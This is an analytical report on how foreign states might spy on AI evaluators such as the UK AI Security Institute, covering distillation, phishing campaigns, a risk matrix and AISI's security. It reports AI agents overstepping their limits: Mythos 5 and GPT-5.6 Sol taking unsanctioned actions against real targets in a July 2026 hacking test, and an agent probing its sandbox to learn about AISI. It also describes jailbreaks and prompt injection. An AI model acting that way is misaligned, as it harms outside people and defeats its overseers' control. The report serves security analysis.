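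All of these intrusions except the OPCW attempt succeeded at least in part, and someone had to notice and disclose each one. They show that such attacks happen, but not how often. Agencies rarely announce the attempts they block, and without Microsoft's warning the OCC might still not know about its breach. The cases also don't show whether regulators are easier to steal from than the companies they supervise, since that would require a count of attacks on both, including failed ones.

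## What evaluators hold and what it is worth to a foreign government

Most evaluators never hold a model's weights, a frontier developer's most valuable asset. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often have only black-box access. A spy who copied every file on such an evaluator's computers would still not have the model. Outsiders do occasionally receive weights, and if those weights leak, nobody can undo it. According to Hurel and colleagues, Meta gave LLaMA, then a frontier model, to approved external researchers in February 2023, and the whole model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

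Evaluators usually have access keys to models, records of their tests and some of the developer's documents. Some of this is worthless within weeks, but other parts could help a rival for years.

### Keys to unreleased models

Every evaluator with pre-release access holds credentials for it, typically a key that its software sends to the developer's servers with each request. A foreign government that stole the key could learn before release what the model can do, and could use the model for tasks such as finding flaws in software, until the developer cancelled the key. But the developer may log every prompt, and prompts about a particular company's network would then reveal whom the government was planning to attack.

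An ordinary access key gives a thief a head start only for the few days or weeks of the test, because anyone can query the model once it goes on sale. But if nobody remembers to cancel the key and the developer reuses the account for its next model, the thief gets early access to that one too.

Keys to models with their safeguards off stay valuable for longer because the public never gets those versions. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that when AISI ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking test in July 2026, the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Anthropic later said that the model had internet access during the test and that its cyber safeguards were off. Someone who had stolen AISI's access could presumably have used the same model to attack a target of their own.

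The value of an evaluator's access to an unfiltered model depends on how well the public version's safeguards work. If a spy can get round them with a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass safeguards, there is little reason to steal the evaluator's key. That access becomes more attractive as developers improve their safeguards.

### Transcripts

Testing a model produces transcripts of prompts and replies, often in large numbers, and nearly every evaluator has them. A rival can use them as ready-made training data. A thief who copies them doesn't have to query the model, so the developer's monitoring has nothing to detect.

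Some transcripts also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Rival labs put effort into getting this reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and how another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. An evaluator with access to the raw chain of thought may have thousands of examples.

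Transcripts can stay useful long after the model that produced them is out of date. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, cites a February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan. The researchers trained a small model on plans written by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

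An evaluator's archive would be a narrow training set, covering the risks that worried the evaluator, such as hacking or dangerous biology, but little of the everyday work that makes a model commercially useful. A military or intelligence service might not mind, especially if the archived replies came from a model with its safeguards off and included material that the public version would refuse to write.

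### Findings and unfixed flaws

The evaluator's conclusions are probably more useful to a spy than the raw transcripts, because the evaluator has already picked out what matters. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its classifiers (the filters that screen prompts and replies) learn how to bypass its safeguards. A thief could use those methods on the public model without breaking into the evaluator again. They would work until the developer fixed the flaw or replaced the model, and the thief could not predict when that would happen.

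Results about what a model can do, such as how good the best American models are at hacking, could help a government decide how much to spend on its own AI or how urgently to improve its cyber defences. A patch can't make these findings useless, but they go out of date as new models appear and evaluators publish more.

Some tests also produce secrets unrelated to AI companies. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites a US official who said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test. Whoever keeps the test records has a list of those vulnerabilities. Until engineers repair them, a foreign intelligence service would probably prefer that list to anything about how Mythos works.

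### Developers' papers, private tests and release plans

The contract determines which of a developer's unpublished documents an evaluator receives. Many evaluators get only basic documentation. According to Hurel and colleagues, the documents provided at the deepest of the three access levels include the reasons behind design choices, the developer's internal test results and its security architecture.

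Details of training methods are likely to be the longest-lasting secrets an evaluator has, since a good method can carry over from one model to the next. A rival lab that learned which methods had worked could avoid months of failed experiments, but it would still need the chips, data and engineers to use them. Papers about security could help a spy plan an attack on the developer itself, so they are the clearest case in which stealing from an evaluator might eventually lead to the theft of model weights.

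Evaluators write private test sets and keep the questions secret because a developer that had seen them could train its model to give the right answers. The US government's testing centre examines the AI systems of rival countries, so a foreign lab that had the centre's questions could make its model look safer than it is. Stealing the questions would reveal little about any American model, but it could make the centre's results unreliable for as long as the centre kept using those questions, unaware of the theft.

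Release plans are probably the least valuable item. Anyone testing a model before launch has some idea of the date, and a thief could trade on it, as hackers did with unpublished earnings reports stolen from the US securities regulator. A rival lab could also move its own launch. But the information loses its value on the day of the announcement, and it would hardly help anyone who wanted to train on the new model's outputs. When Anthropic released a model during a campaign by the Chinese lab MiniMax to collect its models' outputs, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so advance notice could have saved it a day at most.

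### How much a thief could extract with one key

A stolen key sounds most alarming as a tool for distillation. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the key allows 1 million tokens a minute, all of them usable replies, and nobody notices the theft for 10 hours, the thief collects 600 million tokens.

Developers usually measure distillation campaigns in exchanges, each a prompt and its reply. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, 600 million tokens would be 300,000 exchanges.

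In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Lawfare reported that Google had cited a smaller attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. All of these figures come from the companies that said they were targeted.

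| Campaign | Exchanges | The stolen key's 300,000 exchanges, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed attacker, against Gemini | 100,000 | Three times as many |
| DeepSeek, against Claude | Over 150,000 | About twice as many |
| Moonshot, against Claude | Over 3.4 million | 9% |
| MiniMax, against Claude | Over 13 million | 2% |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators, against Claude | 28.8 million | 1% |

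To match the Alibaba campaign, the thief would have to run the key continuously at full speed for 40 days. These figures depend on the length of each exchange. If exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, as they might in long coding sessions, the 10 hours would yield only 60,000 exchanges, fewer than any campaign in the table.

A single key is therefore a poor substitute for a large campaign, but even a few thousand good answers can be useful. AsiaOne reported that in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, an attacker using the stolen key could collect 5,000 answers in 10 minutes. Training on them could improve a model at selected tasks, but distillation can't reproduce everything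 a leading model can do, and it still requires powerful chips.

The developer might also be slow to notice a thief using an evaluator's access. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities. An evaluator's normal work can look much the same, because measuring one skill may involve sending a model thousands of variations of a question. A thief who imitated those tests could be harder to spot than one using a newly created customer account.

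Nobody needs to hack an evaluator to distil a model that is already on sale. Uren describes a grey market in which Chinese customers buy access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. The middlemen, known as transfer stations, pass on customers' requests while hiding their origin, and some sell records of the conversations to Chinese model makers. An evaluator's key is valuable only for what this market can't supply, namely unreleased models, versions with safeguards turned off and perhaps the raw chain of thought.

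### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

The US government made its most detailed public case about distillation in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026, after a similar White House accusation in April. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. Z.AI alone had taken billions of tokens, so the 600 million in the example would be less than a third of its total.

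The agencies said that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They said the companies gained access through ordinary developer accounts, cloud providers, transfer stations and premium subscriptions shared between staff, none of which involves an evaluator.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance but said she had not read the specific reports,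 according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026). Neither ministry seems to have answered the claims about particular companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) pointed out this gap in the Foreign Ministry's response.

Distillation is common, as the Chinese government says, and is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Accounts differ on how much it has helped China. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

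For evaluators, the dispute matters mostly as evidence of demand for model outputs. Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation. People who put this much effort into getting outputs from public models would presumably also want outputs from unreleased ones.

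### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to rank the dangers of giving evaluators access. Their access–risk matrix, published by RUSI in May 2026, is based on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. They drew on 39 experts in total, and participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. The Google-sponsored taskforce behind the matrix included members from Google DeepMind and from evaluators such as METR, Irregular and FAR.AI, according to RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*. It helps that both developers and evaluators took part, because developers have an interest in stressing the risks of outside access and evaluators have an interest in playing them down.

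Each row of the matrix is a kind of access and each column a kind of risk. There are seven risk categories:

- Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or through distillation.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer trained a model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation means altering the model itself, for example by planting a hidden behaviour.
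- Jailbreaks get round a model's safeguards without changing the model.
- Credential compromise is the theft of an evaluator's keys or passwords.
- Accidental exposure is a leak that nobody intended.
- Access persistence means that an evaluator's access continues after it should have ended.

An eighth column covers weaponisation, the harm someone might do with a model's abilities. Hurel and colleagues treat this as a possible outcome of the other seven.

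They rate a risk high if the access is a main way of carrying out the attack and the attack would be much harder without it, medium if the access helps significantly, and low if it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings describe how much the access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

| Kind of access | High | Medium | Low | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
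| Prompts and replies | 1 | 4 | 2 | Jailbreaks |
| Reading the model's internals | 2 | 4 | 0 | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | 4 | 3 | 0 | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | 0 | 4 | 1 | None |
| Training data | 2 | 3 | 1 | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | 1 | 3 | 2 | Accidental exposure |
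| Connected tools and systems | 1 | 1 | 0 | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 2 | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that what they call write access, the ability to change a model's internals, is the most dangerous kind of access. The ratings support this, as write access received four highs and no lows. Someone with write access could remove a model's safeguards or make it misbehave in ways that are hard to detect. The danger to the public is smaller if the evaluator works on a separate copy, because the changes never reach the released model.

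They put evaluation results among the lowest risks overall, together with prompts and replies. That is harder to reconcile with their ratings, since they rate the accidental exposure of evaluation results as high, while configuration has no high ratings. Their reason for the high rating is that a leak could reveal sensitive findings and methods. The low overall ranking and the high rating for exposure are compatible, because test results won't let anyone copy or alter a model, but they are easy to leak and the evaluator always has them.

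The bigger problem for a study of espionage is that no column fits the deliberate theft of a report. Accidental exposure excludes it by definition, and model theft means copying the model. Stealing AISI's findings on a model's hacking skills, just to learn them, would fall partly under credential compromise and partly under jailbreaks, which are both rated only medium for evaluation results. The low overall ranking of evaluation results is therefore weak evidence that a foreign government would not want them.

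The matrix also leaves out government testers. It covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Government institutes are more obvious targets for spies and may hold national security findings that a private evaluator would never see, so the ratings could understate their risks. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Their real-world examples are mostly of similar failures elsewhere, because little public information exists about incidents involving evaluators.

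### Evaluators with several clients

One of those examples shows why an evaluator is worth more to a thief when it works for several developers. In August 2025 Google reported that hackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. The hackers used the tokens to get into those records and take large amounts of data. If an evaluator held keys to several developers' models, hackers who broke in could use those keys in the same way.

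The evaluator's files also contain a comparison of competing developers' unreleased models, which no developer has. If an evaluator has given the same hacking tests to models from three companies, its results show who is ahead and by how much. They may also reveal a jailbreak that works on all three, which would be much more useful than one that the next update to a single model might block. AISI has been testing models since 2023, so its records could also show how quickly each company is improving.

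Some of this information is in people's heads. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A foreign intelligence service would also have reason to recruit or trick an evaluator's staff, since one person may know how several developers build and protect their models.

A developer negotiating a contract has little reason to consider what the evaluator holds for other clients, so it will ask for enough security to protect its own material. A spy will decide how much effort to make based on everything the evaluator holds. With five clients, that material could be worth several times what any one of them planned for, though probably less than five times, because developers use many of the same methods and the fifth client's material would reveal less than the first's. The evaluator can reduce the total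 by deleting each client's material when the work ends, but then it loses the old results it would need to compare new models with earlier ones.

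## Which states have gone after AI organisations, and by what routes

The best-documented attempts to hack people because of their work on AI all have suspected Chinese origins. The hackers first targeted a developer's staff in May 2024, and later experts who advise on AI policy. No public report of these attempts names an AI evaluator as a target or victim.

### The 2024 emails to OpenAI's staff

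In May 2024, hackers sent an AI-themed email to fewer than 10 people. Opening the attachment would have installed SugarGh0st RAT, a program that lets an outsider control the computer, record keystrokes and copy files. All the targets seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, according to a *Security Brief* by the email security company Proofpoint, which did not name the organisation.

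The target was almost certainly OpenAI. In *SweetSpecter* (2024), published that October, OpenAI said it had received a tip in May that hackers posing as ChatGPT users were emailing its staff. The malware and the attachment's name, "some problems.zip", matched those in the other company's report. The two companies were therefore probably describing one campaign, and counting their reports as two attacks would overstate the evidence.

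The hackers emailed OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails to work addresses, but an employer can't filter personal accounts. The company contacted the people it believed were targets and said the attempts had failed, without explaining how those on personal accounts did.

The evidence for Chinese involvement is reasonable but not strong. Proofpoint based its attribution on signs that the malware's operators spoke Chinese, and said it had no other intelligence to support it. OpenAI referred to a "suspected China-based adversary", and *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) was similarly cautious. Neither company said the Chinese government had ordered the campaign. The group's earlier targets included a South Asian government organisation and an international media organisation,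 which looks more like the work of an intelligence service than of ordinary criminals.

Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, partly because they had asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel". It also suggested a link to American efforts, reported by Reuters on 8 May, to restrict China's access to the technology. Proofpoint first saw the malicious attachment that day, so the hackers had probably prepared it before the story came out. They could still have been reacting to the general tightening of American controls.

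The group also used ChatGPT. OpenAI banned accounts that shared the hackers' infrastructure. The users had asked about software vulnerabilities and topics that would interest government employees, and had requested variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI judged that its models had given them only what they could have found elsewhere.

### Policy experts become targets

In the summer of 2025, a Chinese campaign unrelated to AI used similar methods on people in neighbouring fields. According to The Hacker News (2025), a group called TA415 posed as the chair of a congressional committee on competition with China and as the US-China Business Council to reach people in government, think tanks and universities who worked on trade and economic policy. In an unusually specific attribution, SecurityWeek reported that TA415 is a private contractor to the Chinese government, operating in Chengdu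 under the name Chengdu 404 Network Technology. Such a contractor could presumably be assigned to target AI evaluators next without changing its methods.

A different group, TA419, did go after people in AI policy. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group had been trying to steal passwords from people at American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025. In February 2026 it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the US military's use of Claude, a controversial subject at the time.

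The group began another attempt on 8 July 2026, according to Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026). It impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The emails invited people to join a fictitious AI policy committee or contribute to a fictitious report on export controls. The hackers waited for a reply before sending a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page.

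The July campaign targeted fewer than 10 people at a handful of organisations, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story. The only target publicly identified is Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He told Reuters that the invitation "felt slightly, nebulously off", so he checked with others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. Proofpoint did not say whether any of the other targets were deceived.

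Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, which matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. It had more evidence than in 2024, but Otto points out that Proofpoint still did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. Greig (2026), in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, goes further and calls the hackers government-backed. His headline is a little misleading, since the targets he describes worked for universities, think tanks and law firms. China has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage.

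The message from the fake Anthropic employee is the most worrying one for evaluators, because their staff correspond with developers as part of their job. An email from someone at Anthropic asking for comments on a document would seem quite normal to them, so the hackers would not need to invent a committee to explain the request.

Proofpoint withheld the targets' names, so an evaluator could have been among them without the public knowing. But it described them as experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, which sounds more like policy advisers than people who test models. The evaluator Irregular made the news in August 2026 after models from three developers broke into real computer systems during its tests, but no foreign state was involved. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the firm blamed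 a fault in the test environment.

The public evidence is also skewed towards attacks that security companies can see. Proofpoint filters email, so it finds malicious emails. It would be much less likely to notice an intelligence officer befriending a researcher at a conference, or a thief using a valid key. The lack of known attacks on evaluators is therefore only modest evidence that nobody has tried.

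### What each government would want

**China** has the clearest motive. The 2024 hackers seem to have wanted technical information, while Proofpoint thought the July 2026 campaign suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". A government testing institute has both kinds of information, because its staff test unreleased models and advise officials on what to do about them. Chinese developers also want the outputs of American models for distillation, which would be another reason to break in. No public evidence shows that Chinese hackers have reasoned this way about evaluators, but the motive follows fairly directly from what they have already tried to get elsewhere.

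States might also use evaluators' findings as propaganda. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert campaign from China that tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centres and energy prices. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had reached many people. A leaked government report on an American model's dangerous behaviour would probably get more attention, particularly if the leakers edited it, as happened with the European Medicines Agency's emails.

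None of the documented attempts to hack AI specialists has been linked to **Russia**, so its likely motives have to be inferred from cases outside AI, above all its attempt to hack the chemical weapons inspectorate. A government that wanted to read the inspectors' findings might also want to know what AISI knows about AI-assisted hacking, especially which tricks defeat a model's safeguards. Russia is further behind in AI than China, so details of training methods would probably be less useful to it than a model it could use immediately.

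**North Korea** mainly needs money, which its hackers and remote workers bring in. An evaluator has little cash to steal, but a model with its safeguards off could help hackers find flaws in the software of banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. Google reported in November 2026 that Chinese and North Korean groups were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). The use of AI to analyse stolen information matters for evaluators because their archives of test transcripts might once have been too large for a small team of spies to read.

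The case for **Iran** is the most speculative, though its hackers have the right skills. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, a group known as Charming Kitten routinely poses as journalists or scholars to get information from foreign policy experts. The group sometimes invents several people in the same email conversation to make the approach more convincing. But the targets Paul Hastings describes were not AI researchers. Iran has no frontier developer that could use training secrets, so it would probably be more interested in jailbreaks and in findings about cyberattacks or weapons.

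### Stolen credentials

Hackers who want an evaluator's documents can start by stealing a staff member's email password. Two-step verification makes this harder, but the fake sign-in page in the TA419 campaign could get round it. The victim completed the second step as usual, and the hackers captured the logged-in session along with the password.

Hackers can sometimes get in without the victim making a mistake. Paul Hastings cites a 2023 incident in which hackers linked to China read senior officials' email by abusing cloud tokens, which services accept as proof that a user has already logged in. Training staff to recognise suspicious messages would have done little to prevent this.

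Evaluators query models with keys that a program can use without anyone approving a login on a phone. Whoever copies a key can use it from elsewhere unless the developer restricts where requests may come from. No state is publicly known to have stolen an evaluator's key, but state hackers have stolen other kinds of keys, including the one they used to get into the US Treasury in 2024.

### Suppliers and shared software

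Like that Treasury key, the tokens in the 2025 Drift theft came from a supplier. Salesloft, the company behind the Drift chatbot, said the hackers were mainly searching the customer records for further credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service. Hurel and colleagues, who recount the case, do not attribute it to a state.

Because the thieves were looking for credentials, this sort of attack is hard to contain. An evaluator that doesn't use Drift could still be exposed if a developer or contractor that does has pasted one of the evaluator's passwords into a support request. The evaluator might not find out, because the first company to discover the theft would have to realise whose passwords were in its records.

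State hackers also reach better-defended organisations through their weaker partners. The alleged Chinese intruders at the European Medicines Agency reportedly came in through a German university. An evaluator that works with academic researchers could be vulnerable in the same way. Such researchers are already under attack in Asia, where the security firm Cisco Talos found a Chinese campaign that affected or targeted 16 organisations in eight countries between September 2025 and July 2026. Talos found the campaign while investigating emails to Taiwanese academics, think tanks and civil society groups, Greig reported. It counted about 350 compromised machines.

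### Recruited and planted insiders

Employees can steal secrets they already have access to without hacking anything. According to Hurel and colleagues, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2025 with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, accusing him of taking information about the hardware and software behind the data centres where Google trains AI models. Few evaluators would have that kind of information, but the case illustrates how one trusted employee of an AI developer could take secrets that an outsider would struggle to reach.

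North Korea plants people in companies by having them apply for ordinary remote jobs under stolen or purchased identities. An accomplice in the US keeps the company's laptop at home, often with many other laptops in a "laptop farm", so that the worker seems to be logging in from there. The worker does the job, and the North Korean government gets much of the salary.

In October 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against 14 people over a North Korean remote work scheme (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). The workers had earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). In September, federal agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. According to Greig, the Justice Department would not say whether the charges and the raids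 were connected, though other coverage treated them as one operation.

The workers seem to have wanted wages more than secrets. They received $3 million from 70 companies, or about $43,000 per company, which is roughly a few months of a software engineer's salary. But even some cybersecurity companies hired them, and a worker who applied for the salary could still copy whatever the job gave access to.

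South Korean police are also investigating a suspected North Korean who used a false identity to get a job at a private company in 2025 and did development work. It is the first such case the authorities have disclosed, according to *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026). Neither the American nor the South Korean reports mention an AI evaluator. A small evaluator that hires engineers remotely could plausibly hire such workers, even if they had no particular interest in AI when they applied. A government institute that vets its staff in person would be much harder to fool.

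### Access left open

The easiest way in may be an old evaluator account that somebody forgot to close, a risk that Hurel and colleagues call access persistence. A hacker's activity on it would look like the evaluator's own, and nobody at the evaluator would be watching it.

Their real-world example doesn't quite fit, because it involved a badly configured folder rather than an account that should have expired. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to anyone online, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The report gave no evidence that anyone had misused the contents, and no state is known to have been involved. The case does show that a developer's information can become public through a mistake at another company.

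Meta's loss of its LLaMA model in 2023 was far more serious. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, later complained that Meta had given the model to outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying data and software. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure. Meta certainly didn't intend it, but someone probably put the files on BitTorrent deliberately. There is no indication that a foreign government was responsible, but once the weights were online, intelligence services could download them like everybody else.

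## Security at government testing institutes

Government testing institutes can get help from intelligence agencies, vet their staff and sometimes test models on classified networks. They also belong to large bureaucracies that may control their email, pay scales and choice of building. Most say little in public about their defences, so much of the evidence concerns the governments they belong to. AISI has disclosed the most, including accounts published in 2026 of an experiment and an incident that exposed weaknesses in its test systems.

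### AISI's resources and its new department

The AI Security Institute (AISI) receives £66 million a year, which probably pays for some of the more than £15 million in research grants it lists, as well as its 100-odd technical staff and their computers. It has a security team, but the published figures don't show how much it spends on protecting itself.

AISI was part of DSIT, the science and technology department, until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT in his first week. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The same reorganisation moved security vetting, the background checks on people who handle sensitive material, into a new agency.

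Such upheavals make security harder. Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that civil servants in any reorganisation wait to learn who they work for, move offices and get new email addresses. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Staff who are expecting messages about new accounts from people they have never met would be easier to fool with a fake sign-in page, like the one Chinese hackers sent to AI policy experts that same month. There is no public sign that anyone tried this on AISI.

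### What auditors have found

Nobody seems to have published an audit of AISI's security, but audits of the wider British government have found weaknesses. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported significant gaps in the cyber resilience of 58 critical government IT systems. It also found that departments were using at least 228 outdated systems and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack.

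Work on the outdated systems has been slow. In May, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (Mian, 2026), written by DSIT's most senior civil servant, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the department had postponed its work on measuring legacy technology until the autumn. Mian blamed limited resources and restructuring. Two months later, the government abolished the department. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) describes two major projects to deal with inefficient legacy systems at UK Research and Innovation, which funds much of Britain's science. UK Research and Innovation is a separate body, so its old systems need not affect AISI.

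These findings may apply more to AISI's email and documents than to its research platform. The institute is three years old and runs the platform on a cloud provider's machines, so the platform is unlikely to depend on decades-old software. But if staff use their department's systems for email and documents, a spy who wanted AISI's written findings could target those systems instead.

DSIT's list of its most serious risks had ten entries in March 2026, and none mentioned theft from AISI. One covered research security, but it concerned the balance between openness and security across British science. During the 2025–26 financial year, DSIT had closed a risk that included "unauthorised access to sensitive data" and added one about disruption to public services. The omission of AISI is weak evidence of neglect, since a department's top ten risks would not normally cover one institute, and AISI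 may well keep its own list.

The government has been spending more on its defences, and published a £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan in January 2026. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that two pilots using frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities across government systems. The fixes made those systems safer, but a well-equipped attacker might have found the same flaws first.

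### What an AI agent learned from inside a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems and data. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a 2026 test of how much an agent could learn about the institute from inside one. Researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on AISI's research platform and asked it to find out how and why they had put it there. At first they blocked all outside network access, leaving only internal connections to the language models the agent needed.

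The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of the employee running the agent. It also identified AISI's cloud provider and worked out how the institute's systems route and authenticate requests to AI models. One query returned the names of more than 1,000 fine-tuned models, which the agent used to build an accurate timeline of AISI's research themes. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover the same information.

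AISI's own staff had put the agent there and told it to look around, but a hacker who gained control of a single sandbox could presumably have learned the same things. An employee's name would help with a fraudulent email, and the timeline would show which subjects the institute had been studying and when.

The list of models is the most worrying part, because a sandbox set up for one experiment had no obvious need for the names of everyone else's models. An intruder who compromised one account or one test would learn about others, as with the Federal Reserve's bank supervision platform.

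AISI also warned about agents that use outside websites and tools during a test, as many of its evaluations require. An agent might send sensitive information to those services, either through its own reasoning or because of a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text the agent reads. A foreign intelligence service could in principle plant such an instruction and collect the information without logging in to AISI's systems. AISI did not report that anyone had done so.

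### The July 2026 incident

In the July incident, some of the seven AI models in a hacking exercise at the AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. This was not an intrusion by an outsider either. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, and AISI found no resulting harm.

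AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a human attacker could do. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI said that open access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The runs were also not properly isolated from one another, because one agent used the open connection to leave material online that later agents found and used.

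The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they ran might have caught or blocked the behaviour earlier, but the institute had none.

The AISI team in charge of the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. Within an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted how quickly the institute declared an incident and stopped its tests.

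For espionage, the delay before the alert matters more than the hour after it. Up to three days passed between the first unsanctioned action and its discovery, even though Tor traffic is fairly conspicuous. A human thief who copied files through an ordinary cloud service might have gone unnoticed for longer. The hackers who got into the US bank regulator's email went unnoticed for about 21 months. But AISI did show that it could cut off access to powerful models at short notice, which it would have to do if someone stole its keys.

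AISI was fairly frank about its failings, acknowledging that several of the agents' attempts had failed only narrowly, because of human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. It told the people affected, began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and said it intended to have METR do an independent review. METR is a sensible choice for studying how the models behaved, but a review of AISI's defences against foreign spies would probably need a different kind of specialist.

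### The pause and the changes of 1 October

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, it announced it could resume most of its evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had supported the repairs, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

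AISI said it had made the three changes promised in its incident report. It had stopped granting internet access by default, and staff now have to justify it for each evaluation. It had introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It had also reassessed the design of its tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. AISI described these changes as the first phase of the work.

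The first two changes should also hinder a human intruder. Someone trying to copy data out of a test system would face the same network restrictions, and the new monitoring might detect the attempt. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the same principle applies to stolen accounts. None of the three changes directly protects AISI's email or written reports, which may be what a spy wants most.

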